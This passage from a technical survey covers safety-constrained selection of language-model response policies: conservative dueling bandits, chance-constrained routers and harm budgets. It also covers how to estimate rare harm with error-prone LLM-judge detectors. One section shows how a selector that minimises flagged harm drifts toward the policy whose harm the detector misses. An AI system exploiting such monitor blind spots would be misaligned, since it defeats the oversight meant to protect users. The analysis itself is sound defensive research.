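**The fallback must be safe in every context.** Suppose the operator believes C's harm rate is 0.1%, but the true rate for novices is 0.4%. Mixing 21% A with 79% C then gives novices a harm rate of 0.74%. The algorithms treat the fallback's harm rate as known, so more labels on C would not correct the mistake. If C exceeds the limit for some group, such as people in a mental-health crisis, returning to C does not protect that group.

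Pacchiano and colleagues also cover the case where the fallback's reward and harm are unknown. The selector first shows only the fallback until it has estimated both. This adds regret of order $(1-r_0)/(\tau-h_0)^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors, or 62,500 in the running example. Existing records of the fallback's answers could shorten this phase considerably if reviewers have labeled them for harm.

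**The harm model must have the right form.** Suppose it includes whether the user is an expert, but no interaction between expertise and the response policy. Since C has the same known harm rate for experts and novices, the model has to give expertise a weight of zero. It then assigns A one harm rate for everyone, which is 0.47% if nine users in ten are experts. As labels accumulate, the error bar shrinks around this figure and the selector starts showing A to novices, who face a 2% risk. By its own estimates, the algorithm would be meeting the per-round limit throughout.

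CS-UCCB switches permanently to the fallback if no candidate harm function fits the data closely enough. This check is only partial, because a wrong model can fit well overall when the group it gets wrong is small.

**The selector needs harm feedback on the answers it shows.** Preference votes can't replace this feedback, and the effects of bad advice may not appear for weeks. In practice, reviewers or automated detectors would label harmful answers. If they miss half of them, a 0.5% limit on labeled harm allows a true rate of 1%.

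### When reward comes only from comparisons

The theorems by Pacchiano and colleagues, Hu and colleagues, and Dragazis and Pacchiano all assume numerical rewards. An operator could meet this assumption with ratings or thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, although the linear version also requires the average rating to be linear in the features. The guarantees don't automatically apply when users only say which of two answers they prefer.

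Harm estimation changes least, because a reviewer can label each displayed answer separately. A duel therefore produces two harm labels, and the selector can calculate the same upper estimates as before. It can restrict its choice to pairs, or random mixtures of pairs, that meet the limit.

The part of the proof that deals with reward must be redone, because votes reveal only utility differences. The selector therefore has to use the uncertainty of a pair, and $1/\kappa$ enters the error bars. The new proof may not need the fallback's absolute utility. Pacchiano and colleagues' proof depends on how far the fallback's reward falls below the best permitted one, and comparisons with the fallback can estimate such a difference. An extension is therefore plausible, but it would still require a proof that the permitted pairs provide enough information. However, Deb and colleagues show that reusing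 a safety test designed for numerical rewards without changing it can cause regret to grow linearly, even when the selector knows the baseline's utilities exactly. Their own guarantees for comparisons limit cumulative loss relative to a baseline, not harm in each round.

Mixing with the fallback also works differently in a duel, because showing C twice keeps the user safe but gives no information about utilities. Suppose the selector mixes such rounds with comparisons of A and B among novices. The pair A and B has a harm rate of 1.2% per answer, so the 0.5% limit allows it in at most 36% of rounds. The 740 comparisons from the running example then take about 2,000 rounds. The harm rate stays within the limit throughout, but A still gives novices about 15 harmful answers, as many as without the limit.

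## Limiting harm and loss over the whole run

A cumulative constraint lets the selector make all 740 comparisons of A with B at once, as long as later answers cause less harm. Suppose novices will get 10,000 answers in total, and no more than 50 may be harmful. Because harmful answers occur at random, the selector must keep the expected number to about 40 to have a 95% chance of staying within 50. Showing B every time would just about achieve this, since 0.4% of B's answers are harmful.

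The 740 comparisons cause about 18 harmful answers, so the limit allows an expected 22 more among the other 8,520 answers. B can write only about 4,570 of those 8,520, and C has to write the remaining 3,950. If the selector had never tried A, B could have written the answers for all the novices. The run stays within the limit, but later novices get worse answers to make up for the harm done during the test.

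A limit on the total doesn't control when the harm occurs, either. The selector could assign the first 1,580 answers to A and the rest to C. The expected total would again be 40, but 32 of those harmful answers would go to the first 16% of novices.

### A price on missed targets

A selector can enforce a total by keeping a running record of how far it has fallen behind. *Chance-Constrained Personalized LLM Routing with Online Preference Learning* (Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant, 2026) does this for a router that chooses among language models with known costs between 0 and 1. The user reports whether each answer was satisfactory. The router tries to spend as little as possible while satisfying the user in at least a share $1-\epsilon$ of $T$ requests, with probability at least $1-\delta$. A requirement on the probability of an outcome is called a *chance constraint*.

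The router needs a fallback model that satisfies users with a known probability $\nu$ in every context, and $\nu$ must be above $1-\epsilon$. Each round then has four steps.

1. Fit a logistic regression to the earlier satisfaction reports, leaving out those on the fallback. For each model $a$, add an error bar to the estimated probability of satisfaction, which gives an optimistic estimate $U_t(a)$. For the fallback, use $\nu$.
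2. Choose the model with the lowest value of $c(a)-\lambda_t U_t(a)$, where $c(a)$ is its cost.
3. Show the answer and record $Y_t=1$ if it was satisfactory and $Y_t=0$ if not.
4. Update the price:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\max\{0,\;\lambda_t+\eta(1-\epsilon+\rho-Y_t)\}.$$

The price $\lambda_t$ determines how much extra cost the router accepts for a higher chance of satisfaction. It rises after an unsatisfactory answer and normally falls after a satisfactory one. The step size $\eta$ sets how fast the price changes, and the *safety buffer* $\rho$ makes the router aim slightly above the real target. Methods that adjust such a price alongside the choices are called *primal-dual*.

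Suppose the target is 80% satisfaction over 1,000 requests. A cheap model costs 0.1 and satisfies 70% of users, while a stronger one costs 0.5 and satisfies 90%. If the estimates are accurate, the router switches to the stronger model once the price passes 2, which is the extra cost of 0.4 divided by the extra satisfaction of 0.2. With $\eta=0.158$ and $\rho=0.047$, each unsatisfactory answer raises the price by 0.134 and each satisfactory one lowers it by 0.024. The price starts at zero, so the router uses the cheap model for roughly the first 86 requests, about 26 of which get unsatisfactory answers. After that, the price stays near 2 and the router alternates between the models.

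Adding up the updates shows why the buffer is necessary. Over the whole run, the number of unsatisfactory answers is at most

$$\epsilon T-\rho T+\frac{\lambda_{T+1}}{\eta}.$$

If the price ends at 2, the last term is about 13 answers. Without a buffer, and if the price was never cut off at zero, the router would satisfy 787 users instead of 800. The price can influence the choice of model only while it is positive, and a positive price at the end means the run fell short. The buffer adds 47 answers to the target, which more than covers this shortfall of 13.

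The proof must therefore show that the price $\lambda_t$ stays bounded. Costs differ by at most 1, so the router never picks a model whose optimistic estimate is more than $1/\lambda_t$ below the fallback's, and this gap is small when the price is high. The chosen model's real chance of satisfaction can then miss the target only if its error bar is wide. This can happen only a limited number of times, by the same argument that limits the sum of the error bars' widths in the standard regret bound.

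### The guarantee and the experiments

For long enough runs, Anjarlekar and colleagues prove that the router meets the chance constraint. Its extra expected cost, compared with the best fixed rule that knows every satisfaction probability and meets the same constraint, is of order

$$\frac{\big(d+\sqrt{\log(4/\delta)}\big)\sqrt T}{\kappa\,(\nu-1+\epsilon)},$$

where $\kappa$ is now the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the possible satisfaction scores. The factor $\nu-1+\epsilon$ is the margin by which the fallback beats the target. It is the same quantity as the safety gap in the per-round bounds, so a fallback that barely meets the target again makes learning expensive.

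The theorem sets the buffer at $5\sqrt{2\log(4/\delta)}/\sqrt T$, which is about $14.8/\sqrt T$ at 95% confidence. For 1,000 requests this is 47 percentage points, more than twice the 20-point allowance for unsatisfactory answers. The router would then aim for an impossible satisfaction rate of 127%, so the penalty for missing the target would rise after every answer, good or bad. The buffer falls below 20 points only after about 5,500 requests and below one point after more than two million.

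The experiments use much smaller constants. Their buffer is 0.15 for 100 requests and shrinks with $\sqrt T$, which makes it about a tenth of the theoretical value. They also multiply the theoretical error bar by 0.005. After 1,000 rounds, the reduced error bar covered 83.4% of the observed errors. The theorem doesn't apply to these settings, and the evidence that they work comes from simulation.

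That evidence is fairly good for the synthetic problem, which has five models, eight features and runs of 1,000 requests. Over 1,000 trials, Anjarlekar and colleagues found that the router met its target close to the required 95% of the time as they varied the allowance. Two competitors failed the chance constraint: a router modeled on BaRP, which has no constraint, and a primal-dual method that controls only expected satisfaction. In a separate test with an 80% target, removing either the price updates or the buffer made the router cheaper, but it then met the target in almost none of the trials, as the formula above predicts for the buffer.

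The test with real language models is weaker evidence. The researchers took 100 queries from WildBench v2, a benchmark of user requests, and collected answers from five models. A small judge model scored each answer on correctness, relevance, completeness, clarity, conciseness and safety. A logistic formula with fixed weights turned the six scores into simulated satisfaction. No user rated an answer, and the simulated satisfaction followed the same type of model that the router fits. If the judge's scores also served as the router's features, a live system would have to generate and judge all five answers before choosing one. In the test, a looser target shifted requests to Qwen3.8-27B, the cheapest model, and reduced costs, while a stricter one favored DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

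Another experiment gave three simulated users the same requests but different preferences. Separate estimates and prices for each user cost less than pooled ones, and both versions met the target. With separate prices, however, each user's number of requests determines that user's buffer. For a student who asks 24 questions, the theoretical buffer is about 3, or 300 percentage points.

### Routers for service agreements

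Commercial providers often promise a minimum quality in a service-level agreement, so they have a reason to control satisfaction over a whole run. *MESS+* (2025) presents a router for such agreements that learns during use how likely each model is to satisfy a request. The router sends requests to cheap models where it can, and the paper claims a guarantee that it will meet the agreement. *Cost-Optimal LLM Routing with Limited User Feedback under User Satisfaction Guarantees* (Woisetschläger, Mammadli and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same conflict between cost and quality.

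Anjarlekar and colleagues call this second router SLARouter and say it has a satisfaction guarantee but no personalization. In their synthetic comparison, a router modeled on it cost more on average because it ignored context. Such a router can raise overall satisfaction by using an expensive model more often, but it can't reserve that model for the requests that need it. The comparison used an imitation of SLARouter on a problem where context mattered, so it is weak evidence of how the original performs with limited feedback, the situation named in its paper's title.

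Ignoring context would be a bigger problem when limiting harm than when limiting cost, because a limit on total harm allows most of the harmful answers to go to novices.

### When "satisfactory" means "harmless"

An operator could apply the price mechanism to harm by counting an answer as satisfactory if it is harmless. In the running example, $\epsilon$ would be the harm limit of 0.5%, and the fallback C would have $\nu=99.9\%$. The guarantee would then cover the number of harmful answers that actually occur, which operators often want to limit. But the mechanism is poorly suited to these numbers because harm is so rare.

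The proof works only if the buffer is smaller than the safety gap, which is 0.4 percentage points here. The theoretical buffer needs about 13.7 million requests to meet this condition. The dependence on $\kappa$ is also worse than for preferences, because to represent a harm rate of 0.2%, the harm model needs a part of the logistic curve where the slope is only about 0.002. With the running example's four features and 10,000 requests, the bound on the extra cost is then about 76 million before constants, although the extra cost can't exceed 10,000.

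The price also reacts slowly when harm is rare. Suppose A costs 0.5 less than C and the selector must choose between them for novices. A's harm rate is 1.9 percentage points higher, so the price has to reach $0.5/0.019\approx26$ before the selector switches to C. With the constants from the experiments, scaled to 10,000 requests, the price would reach only about 15 by the end. A would therefore write every answer, and about 200 answers would be harmful, when the limit is 50. With the theorem's constants, the selector would switch after about 190 requests and then use C for the rest of the run, because the buffered target would be impossible to reach. A setting between these two would probably be usable, but the operator would have to find it by simulation.

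The router uses optimistic estimates of satisfaction, so it treats a response policy with no harm data as almost certainly harmless. The per-round methods in the previous section treat an untested response policy as dangerous. Optimism is reasonable when a bad answer only disappoints someone and later answers can make up for it. When answers can cause harm, however, optimism leads the router to use the least tested response policies early. The guarantee permits this because it covers only the total at the end.

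The operator also has to supply the costs in advance. That works if the goal is to save money, but the selector has to learn lost utility from votes. A version that learned utility and harm together would need a new proof. It would also need a harm label for every answer, including the fallback's, because each label changes the price. The fallback must also be equally reliable in every context, an assumption that Anjarlekar and colleagues hope to relax in future work.

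### Spending a budget against a baseline

An operator replacing an existing assistant may care less about an absolute target than about whether users are worse off than before. *Conservative bandits* limit this loss by requiring that, throughout the run, the selector's total reward stay above a fraction $1-\alpha$ of what a trusted *baseline* would have earned.

CLUCB, which Deb and colleagues attribute to Kazerouni and colleagues in 2017, is a well-known algorithm for numerical rewards. It calculates a lower bound on the total reward of its own choices so far and adds the known reward from rounds in which it used the baseline. It tries something new only if the combined total would still meet the requirement. Suppose the baseline gets a thumbs up 80% of the time and $\alpha$ is 5%. After 100 rounds with the baseline, the total reward is 80 and the requirement is 76. The algorithm can then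 use an unknown response policy for five rounds and still meet the requirement, even if every answer in those rounds fails.

Comparisons don't provide the lower bound that this test needs. Deb and colleagues construct an example in which each item has one feature that is always 1 and another that is a random number between 0 and 1. With $\alpha=5\%$, an item's utility is 0.5 plus about 0.24 times the second feature. The constant 0.5 cancels in every comparison, so a model without it predicts the votes equally well, and the confidence set never excludes that model. CLUCB's test therefore uses a lower bound of at most 0.24 for each new pair, while the baseline's known utility is at least 0.5.

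To pass the test, the selector has to fall back on the baseline in at least 47.5% of rounds, however long it runs. None of these fallbacks are necessary, because the baseline is always the worse of the two available items and any pair would be safe. Deb and colleagues prove that regret then grows linearly with high probability, though the loss they prove is only about 17 units of utility per 10,000 rounds. They attribute the problem to using CLUCB's test unchanged. If the selector knows the baseline's utilities, it can instead add up estimated differences from the baseline, and in this example the constant then drops out.

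### Certifying a pair by its utility gap

To avoid absolute utilities altogether, Deb and colleagues define the *preference score* of a response policy as its chance of beating the best one available:

$$s_t(a)=\sigma\big(u(x_t,a)-u(x_t,a_t^*)\big).$$

The best response policy has a score of one half because it is tied with itself. For novices in the running example, B scores 0.50, A 0.45 and C 0.31. If $a_t^0$ is the baseline in round $t$, the constraint for every round $n$ is

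$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\max\{s_t(a_t),s_t(b_t)\}\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)\sum_{t=1}^{n}s_t(a_t^0).$$

Only the better of the two displayed answers counts. The constraint must hold after every round, so unlike the router's guarantee, it doesn't let the selector lose a lot early and make up for it later.

MaxInP-BC adds a safety budget to MaxInP, the rule that drops clearly inferior response policies and then shows the pair with the greatest width.

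1. Find the pair that MaxInP would show. Call its width $w_t$.
2. Calculate $\bar g_t=\min\{D,\,2\beta_t w_t\}$, where $D$ is the largest possible utility difference and $\beta_t$ is the radius of the confidence ellipsoid. With high probability, neither member of the pair is worse than the best response policy by more than $\bar g_t$.
3. Convert this into a score. The slope of the logistic curve is at most one quarter, so the better answer scores at least $\tfrac12-\bar g_t/4$.
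4. Subtract the required amount, $(1-\alpha)s_t(a_t^0)$, and add the result to the budget. If the budget stays at or above zero, show the pair.
5. Otherwise, show the baseline with whichever surviving response policy makes the widest comparison with it, and add $\alpha s_t(a_t^0)$ to the budget instead.

With C as the baseline for novices and $\alpha=5\%$, the required score is about 0.295 per round. If $\bar g_t$ is 2, a new pair has a guaranteed score of zero, so showing it takes 0.295 from the budget. A fallback round adds only 0.0155, so it takes 19 of them to offset one such pair. Once $\bar g_t$ drops below about 0.82, a new pair meets the requirement without drawing on the budget.

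Step 5 differs from what an ordinary conservative bandit does. Showing the baseline twice would be safe, but the selector would stop learning just when it was too uncertain to pass its own test. Any pair that contains the baseline satisfies the constraint, so the selector can choose the other answer for the information the vote will provide. Deb and colleagues show that this comparison is always at least half as wide as the one the test rejected. If the rejected pair is $a$ and $b$, the distance between them can't exceed the distance from $a$ to the baseline plus the distance from the baseline to $b$, so at least one of those two distances must be at least half the distance from $a$ to $b$.

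Their theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the constraint holds after every round, the number of fallback rounds is finite, and regret is of order

$$\frac{d\sqrt T}{\kappa}+\frac{\Delta d^2}{\kappa^2\alpha^2\underline s^2},$$

ignoring logarithms. Here $\Delta$ is the largest gap between the baseline and the best response policy, and $\underline s=\sigma(-\Delta)$ is the baseline's lowest possible score. The operator doesn't need the baseline's exact scores, only an upper limit on $\Delta$.

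The second term is the loss due to caution. It doesn't grow with $T$, so it becomes negligible over a long enough run. But with seven features, $\kappa=0.105$, $\Delta=1$ and $\alpha=5\%$, the term is about 25 million before constants, so in a run of 10,000 rounds the selector could fall back every time without violating the theorem.

### Flexible utilities and the experiments

BTIGW-BC adapts inverse-gap weighting to the same constraint. Inverse-gap weighting draws response policies at random according to their estimated gaps. The regression oracle in BTIGW-BC can fit non-linear utilities but provides no error bar for an individual pair. One shortcut would be to use the oracle's estimated scores in the safety test.

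Deb and colleagues show how this can fail with two items that are exactly tied. The oracle predicts the tie correctly, so its prediction error is zero, but it overrates both items equally relative to the best one. Their true score is 0.25, but their estimated score is 0.40. If the baseline scores 0.40 and $\alpha$ is 25%, the pair needs a score of at least 0.30, so it passes the test even though its true score is too low. More votes on the pair would not correct the mistake, but comparing either item with the baseline would.

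BTIGW-BC instead uses the oracle's guarantee to bound the total regret of all its choices so far. It allows a new pair only if the accumulated savings cover a quarter of that bound. In a fallback round, it shows the baseline with one random draw from the usual distribution and trains the oracle on that vote as well. The constraint again holds after every round with high probability, and the number of fallbacks is finite. Regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds as long as the oracle's total excess loss also grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

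On the synthetic items where MaxInP and inverse-gap weighting showed too many poor pairs at first, Deb and colleagues also ran the two safe algorithms and a selector that always uses the baseline. The safety ratio is again the cumulative score of the better item in each displayed pair, divided by the baseline's cumulative score. The table gives the ratio's lowest average over 50 runs.

| Test | Rule | Required ratio | Lowest average ratio | Regret relative to the unconstrained rule |
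|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear utility, 50 items | MaxInP | 0.95 | 0.839 | 1 |
| | MaxInP-BC | 0.95 | 0.991 | 1.39 |
| | Baseline only | 0.95 | 1 | about 4.9 |
| Quadratic utility, 40 items | Inverse-gap weighting | 0.98 | 0.862 | 1 |
| | BTIGW-BC | 0.98 | 1.014 | 2.69 |
| | Baseline only | 0.98 | 1 | about 6.6 |

Both safe algorithms kept their average ratio above the requirement throughout. Their extra regret was moderate and depended on how strict the constraint was. BTIGW-BC matched or beat ordinary inverse-gap weighting when $\alpha$ was at least 5% or when there were only ten items.

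These runs don't test the theorem directly. The researchers multiplied the theoretical radius by 0.05 for MaxInP-BC and tuned the constants of both safe algorithms to minimize regret without breaking the constraint. The theorem also covers each run separately, but the reported violations refer to the average ratio across 50 runs, so an individual run could fall below the requirement without being reported as a violation.

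### The other answer can still be harmful

The constraint keeps users from seeing two unappealing answers at once, but it doesn't limit harm. In the running example, C has the lowest utility for both experts and novices, so with C as the baseline, any pair of response policies satisfies the constraint. That includes showing A and B to every novice, even though 1.2% of those answers are harmful.

Fallback rounds may be the worst for harm. MaxInP-BC always shows the baseline together with the surviving response policy that makes the widest comparison, which usually has the fewest votes and probably the fewest harm labels. If that policy is A, users read A's answer even if they vote for C, and the pair's harm rate for novices is 1.05% per answer, about ten times that of C alone.

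Counting both answers in the preference score would not solve this, because the score measures only what users like, so the operator also needs a harm model or prior measurements. If existing measurements are reliable enough, the simplest solution is to remove, before the algorithm starts, the response policies that exceed the harm limit for a given type of user. The theorem then applies to the shorter list, with regret measured against the best response policy on it. For novices, MaxInP-BC would choose only between B and C, and even if B produced both answers, the harm rate would be 0.4%.

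Removing policies in advance also helps protect individual groups, because the preference budget is a single total and gains in one group can offset losses in another. Showing experts A instead of C gains about 0.24 per round, so five expert rounds would offset four rounds in which novices saw two answers with scores near zero. Deb and colleagues leave open a stricter version in which every displayed pair must meet the baseline's standard.

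### Duels with a fixed harm budget

A third option is to give harm a fixed budget. For example, the operator might allow 50 harmful answers and stop the service once they are used up. With numerical rewards, such problems are known as *bandits with knapsacks*. *Think Before You Duel* (Deb, Saha and Banerjee, 2024) reports that in the dueling version, no algorithm can learn to keep regret low without further assumptions about the budget.

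Votes may not be enough to determine which policy makes better use of a limited budget. Suppose one response policy has a utility of 2 and uses two units of the budget per answer, while another has a utility of 1 and uses one unit. With 100 units, both produce a total utility of 100 before the service stops. If we add 1 to both utilities, the first policy produces 150 and the second 200, so the second is clearly better. But the difference between their utilities is still 1, so the votes are the same. The selector also needs an estimate of how much an answer is worth compared with no answer, which comparisons between answers don't provide.

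The information a selector needs depends on what happens when the harm budget runs low. If the assistant shuts down, the selector needs some absolute measure of value, such as ratings of single answers or a stated value for keeping the service open. If the assistant switches to a fallback and every user still gets an answer, adding a constant to all utilities raises every strategy's total by the same amount. The selector then only needs to know how much better each response policy is than the fallback, which it can learn from votes. The negative result for knapsacks probably doesn't apply in that case, but a positive result would still need a proof. The operator would also have to reserve part of the budget for the fallback itself. In the running example, C causes an expected 10 harmful answers in 10,000, so if the selector had used up all 50 allowed harmful answers halfway through the run,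 switching to C would not keep it within the limit.

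## Measuring rare harm with imperfect detectors

The running example gives each response policy's harm rate, but a real operator has to estimate it from labeled answers before any of the harm limits can work. Because harm is rare, estimating its rate can take far more labels than the number of votes needed to rank the policies, and the labels contain errors.

### How many labels a limit needs

Suppose reviewers label $n$ independent answers from one response policy and find none harmful. If the true harm rate is $h$, the chance of this result is $(1-h)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the harm rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

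$$(1-h)^n=0.05,\qquad h=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac3n.$$

An operator needs about 600 answers, none of them harmful, to certify a harm rate of at most 0.5%, and about 3,000 to certify 0.1%. The *Clopper-Pearson bound* extends the calculation to samples that contain some harmful answers.

| Harmful answers found | Labels needed for a 0.5% limit | Labels needed for a 0.1% limit |
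|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 950 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 1,260 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 2,100 | 10,500 |
| 10 | 3,400 | 17,000 |

Hoeffding's inequality would require about 60,000 clean answers for the 0.5% limit because it allows for as much random variation as an event that happens half the time, and a rare event varies much less. A selector that uses the exact bound can therefore leave the fallback much sooner.

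Certifying a response policy still takes many labels when its harm rate is just below the limit. B's true harm rate for novices is 0.4%, so a sample of 600 of its answers has only a 9% chance of containing no harmful ones. The operator needs about 29,000 labels to have an 80% chance of showing that B meets the 0.5% limit.

The numbers also grow with the size of the catalogue. Eight response policies and ten user groups make 80 combinations, or cells. If the operator wants 95% confidence that all 80 bounds hold together, a simple method is to divide the 5% error probability equally among them. Each cell then needs

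$$n\approx\frac{\ln(80/0.05)}{0.001}\approx7{,}400$$

clean answers for a 0.1% limit, or about 590,000 in total. Without the joint guarantee the total would still be 240,000.

### Sharing labels across cells

Pooling the ten groups reduces the total to about 41,000, because the operator needs only one bound per response policy. But that bound covers only the average harm rate across groups, weighted by their shares of the sample, so the rate among novices can be high even when the bound is low.

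A less drastic option is an additive model, in which each response policy has its own level of harm and each user group multiplies it by a constant factor. This model has 17 free parameters instead of 80 and would need very roughly a fifth as many labels for the same average precision. It assumes that a group that is twice as vulnerable to one response policy is twice as vulnerable to all of them.

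The running example breaks this assumption. B harms novices twice as often as experts, and C harms both equally often. If the operator has labels on A only from experts, the model multiplies A's 0.3% harm rate among experts by a factor between 1 and 2, so it predicts 0.3% to 0.6% for novices, when the true rate is 2%.

More labels from the same cells would increase confidence in the wrong prediction. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, make the same point about linear reward models, whose approximation error may not disappear with more data. A sensible compromise is to use the shared model to choose which cells to examine, then collect separate labels in the cells where a mistake would do the most damage.

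### Correcting for the detector's errors

An automated detector can label every answer cheaply, but it misses some harmful answers and flags some harmless ones. Its *sensitivity* $s$ is the share of harmful answers it flags, and its *false-alarm rate* $a$ is the share of harmless answers it flags. The total share of flagged answers is

$$f=s\,h+a(1-h).$$

With a true harm rate of 0.5%, a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector flags about 1.4% of answers, and only 29% of those are harmful. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, by solving this equation for $h$:

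$$h=\frac{f-a}{s-a}=\frac{1.395\%-1\%}{80\%-1\%}=0.5\%.$$

Harm is hard to measure here because the false-alarm rate $a$ is twice the harm rate $h$. If the real false-alarm rate were 0.6%, the detector would flag just under 1% of answers, and an operator who assumed a false-alarm rate of 1% would conclude that no answers were harmful. If the real rate were 1.4% and no answers were harmful, the same operator would estimate a harm rate of 0.5%. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 1% to within 0.1 percentage points requires human labels for about 38,000 harmless answers.

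Calibration sets are usually much smaller. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments from scientific reviews were similar. It recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar ones. The observed false-alarm rate is 3.2%, but with only 94 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 9%. That range may be tolerable for measuring something common, but it is far too wide for measuring a harm rate of 0.5%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty from the calibration set, and a method for choosing calibration examples that narrows the interval.

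When a detector has low sensitivity, a flag rate near zero gives almost no information about how much harm there is. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language-model judge that checked transaction agents in production and recognized only about a fifth of the defect patterns. In one case it flagged nothing. These defects were transaction errors, not harmful advice, but a safety detector with the same sensitivity would have the same weakness. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when $s-a$ is small, because small errors in the numerator then produce large changes in the estimate.

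An alternative called PPI++ starts from the harm rate in a sample labeled by people, then adjusts it according to whether the detector flagged a larger or smaller share of answers in the full traffic than in the sample. A poor detector doesn't bias this estimate, provided the sample is representative. But with the error rates above, even unlimited detector labels reduce the variance by only about 23%, so the operator still needs more than three quarters of the human labels it would need without the detector.

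Reviewers can also check every flagged answer and a random sample of the rest. In 10,000 answers with a harm rate of 0.5%, they would check about 140 flagged answers and find 40 harmful. The other 10 harmful answers are among the roughly 9,860 that the detector passed. Under the $3/n$ rule, reviewers must find no harm in a random sample of at least 1,500 of these to show that at most 0.2% are harmful. This method removes the detector's false alarms but not the reviewers' own. If reviewers mislabel one in 500 harmless answers as harmful, they will report C's harm rate as 0.3% instead of 0.1%.

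### When error rates differ

The correction assumes that the detector has the same error rates on every response policy. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* calls this assumption *judge invariance* and notes that operators rely on it whenever they use one calibration set for several models.

Response policies can differ in ways that change the detector's error rates. Suppose policy A harms novices mainly by leaving out warnings, and the detector catches only 20% of these omissions. Policy B mentions dangers in order to warn about them, which raises the false-alarm rate on its harmless answers to 1.5%. The operator applies the overall detection rate of 80% and false-alarm rate of 1% to both policies.

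| Response policy | True harm rate, novices | Share flagged | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 1.38% | 0.48% |
| B | 0.4% | 1.81% | 1.03% |

With a limit of 0.5%, the operator would admit A and reject B, the opposite of the right decision. The same error can happen between user groups, for example if experts' technical vocabulary sets off false alarms.

A calibration that was accurate at first can also fail as the selector learns and changes how often it uses each policy. Suppose two response policies are each harmful 1% of the time. The detector catches 90% of the harm from one and 20% from the other, with no false alarms. While the selector uses them equally, the average sensitivity is 55% and the flag rate is 0.55%, so dividing the flag rate by the sensitivity gives the true harm rate of 1%. A selector trained to reduce flagged harm will move towards the second policy.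 Once it uses only that policy, the flag rate is 0.2% and the corrected estimate, which still assumes 55% sensitivity, is 0.36%. The estimate has fallen by nearly two thirds, although the harm rate is still 1%. Preference votes that reward harm can mislead a selector in a similar way.

The remedy is to calibrate the detector separately for each response policy and each important user group, and to keep sending a random sample of answers to reviewers after deployment. Reviewers then have to do much of the labeling that the detector was supposed to save.

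### Checking while labels arrive

The sample sizes in the first table are valid only if the operator fixes the number of labels in advance. Suppose an operator plans to label 600 answers to test a response policy against a harm limit of 0.5%, and finds a harmful answer. The operator then extends the test to 950 answers, then to 1,260, 1,550 and 1,830, and admits the policy as soon as the bound drops below the limit. A policy whose harm rate is exactly 0.5% should pass 5% of the time, but with five chances it passes about 12% of the time. If the operator kept extending the test indefinitely, the policy would be certain to pass eventually.

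A selector checks its estimates even more often, in principle after every answer. An *anytime-valid* bound allows for this. One way to build it is to imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against the claim that the harm rate is at least 0.5%. Suppose the gambler thinks the rate is nearer 0.1%. After each labeled answer, the gambler's money is multiplied by

$$\frac{1-0.001}{1-0.005}\approx1.004\ \text{ if it was harmless},\qquad \frac{0.001}{0.005}=0.2\ \text{ if it was harmful}.$$

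If the claim is true, these bets break even or lose on average. The chance that the gambler *ever* reaches 20 dollars is then at most one in 20, by an inequality Jean Ville published in 1939. The operator can therefore check the gambler's money after every answer and admit the response policy when the money reaches 20 dollars, while keeping the error probability at most 5%.

This requires fairly few extra labels. The gambler needs about 750 clean answers instead of 600, plus about 400 more for each harmful answer. A response policy with a true harm rate of 0.1% passes after about 1,250 labels on average. A policy near the limit, like B, needs more cautious bets and far more labels.

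We get a *confidence sequence* by running the same bet against every possible harm rate and discarding the rates at which the gambler has reached 20 dollars. It gives a bound for every sample size, and all the bounds hold at once with 95% probability. It also works when earlier results influence which response policy the selector shows next, because the gambler sets each bet before seeing the answer. Detector errors need a separate correction. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) cites recent work by Khosravi and Huo that applies anytime-valid risk control to language models.

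### Testing a response policy before admission

An operator who collects labels before deployment can require each response policy to pass a safety test before it becomes an arm.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) builds such a test into fine-tuning. Its method, HC-RLHF, trains a reward model on human comparisons of which answer is more helpful, and a cost model on separate comparisons of which is more harmful. Both models rely on the Bradley-Terry assumption.

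1. **Candidate selection.** Fine-tune the language model for high reward while keeping a deliberately pessimistic estimate of its average cost below a threshold $\tau$. The estimate adds a multiple of the standard deviation, so the candidate has some room to spare in the test that follows.
2. **Safety test.** Generate answers to $m$ prompts that played no part in the first step, and score them with the cost model. If $\bar c$ is their mean cost and $s_c$ their standard deviation, release the candidate only if

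$$\bar c+\frac{s_c}{\sqrt m}\,t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\le\tau,$$

where $t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}$ is a quantile of Student's t distribution. Otherwise return "No Solution Found", after which the developer can keep the old model.

The probability of releasing a model whose true average cost exceeds $\tau$ is then at most $\delta$. The proof assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed, that the prompts are independent, and that users later send the same kinds of prompt.

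Chittepu and colleagues tested HC-RLHF on Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B against Safe RLHF, an earlier method that also uses a reward model and a cost model but has no safety test. When the cost model rated both methods' answers safe, HC-RLHF's answer had the higher reward 70% of the time for LLaMA and 92% for Qwen2.5-3B. GPT-4 compared the LLaMA versions on 100 new prompts and rated HC-RLHF more helpful on 55 and less helpful on 30, and more harmless on 46 and less harmless on 29. When each method was tested once at each of five stricter thresholds, Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest and HC-RLHF exceeded none.

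They tested the guarantee by repeating the procedure 30 times on the smallest model with $\delta=10\%$, and no run released an unsafe model. By the zero-failure formula above, 30 trials without a failure put the failure rate below 9.5% with 95% confidence, which only just supports the guaranteed limit of 10%. The trials also resampled the same data, so they were not fully independent.

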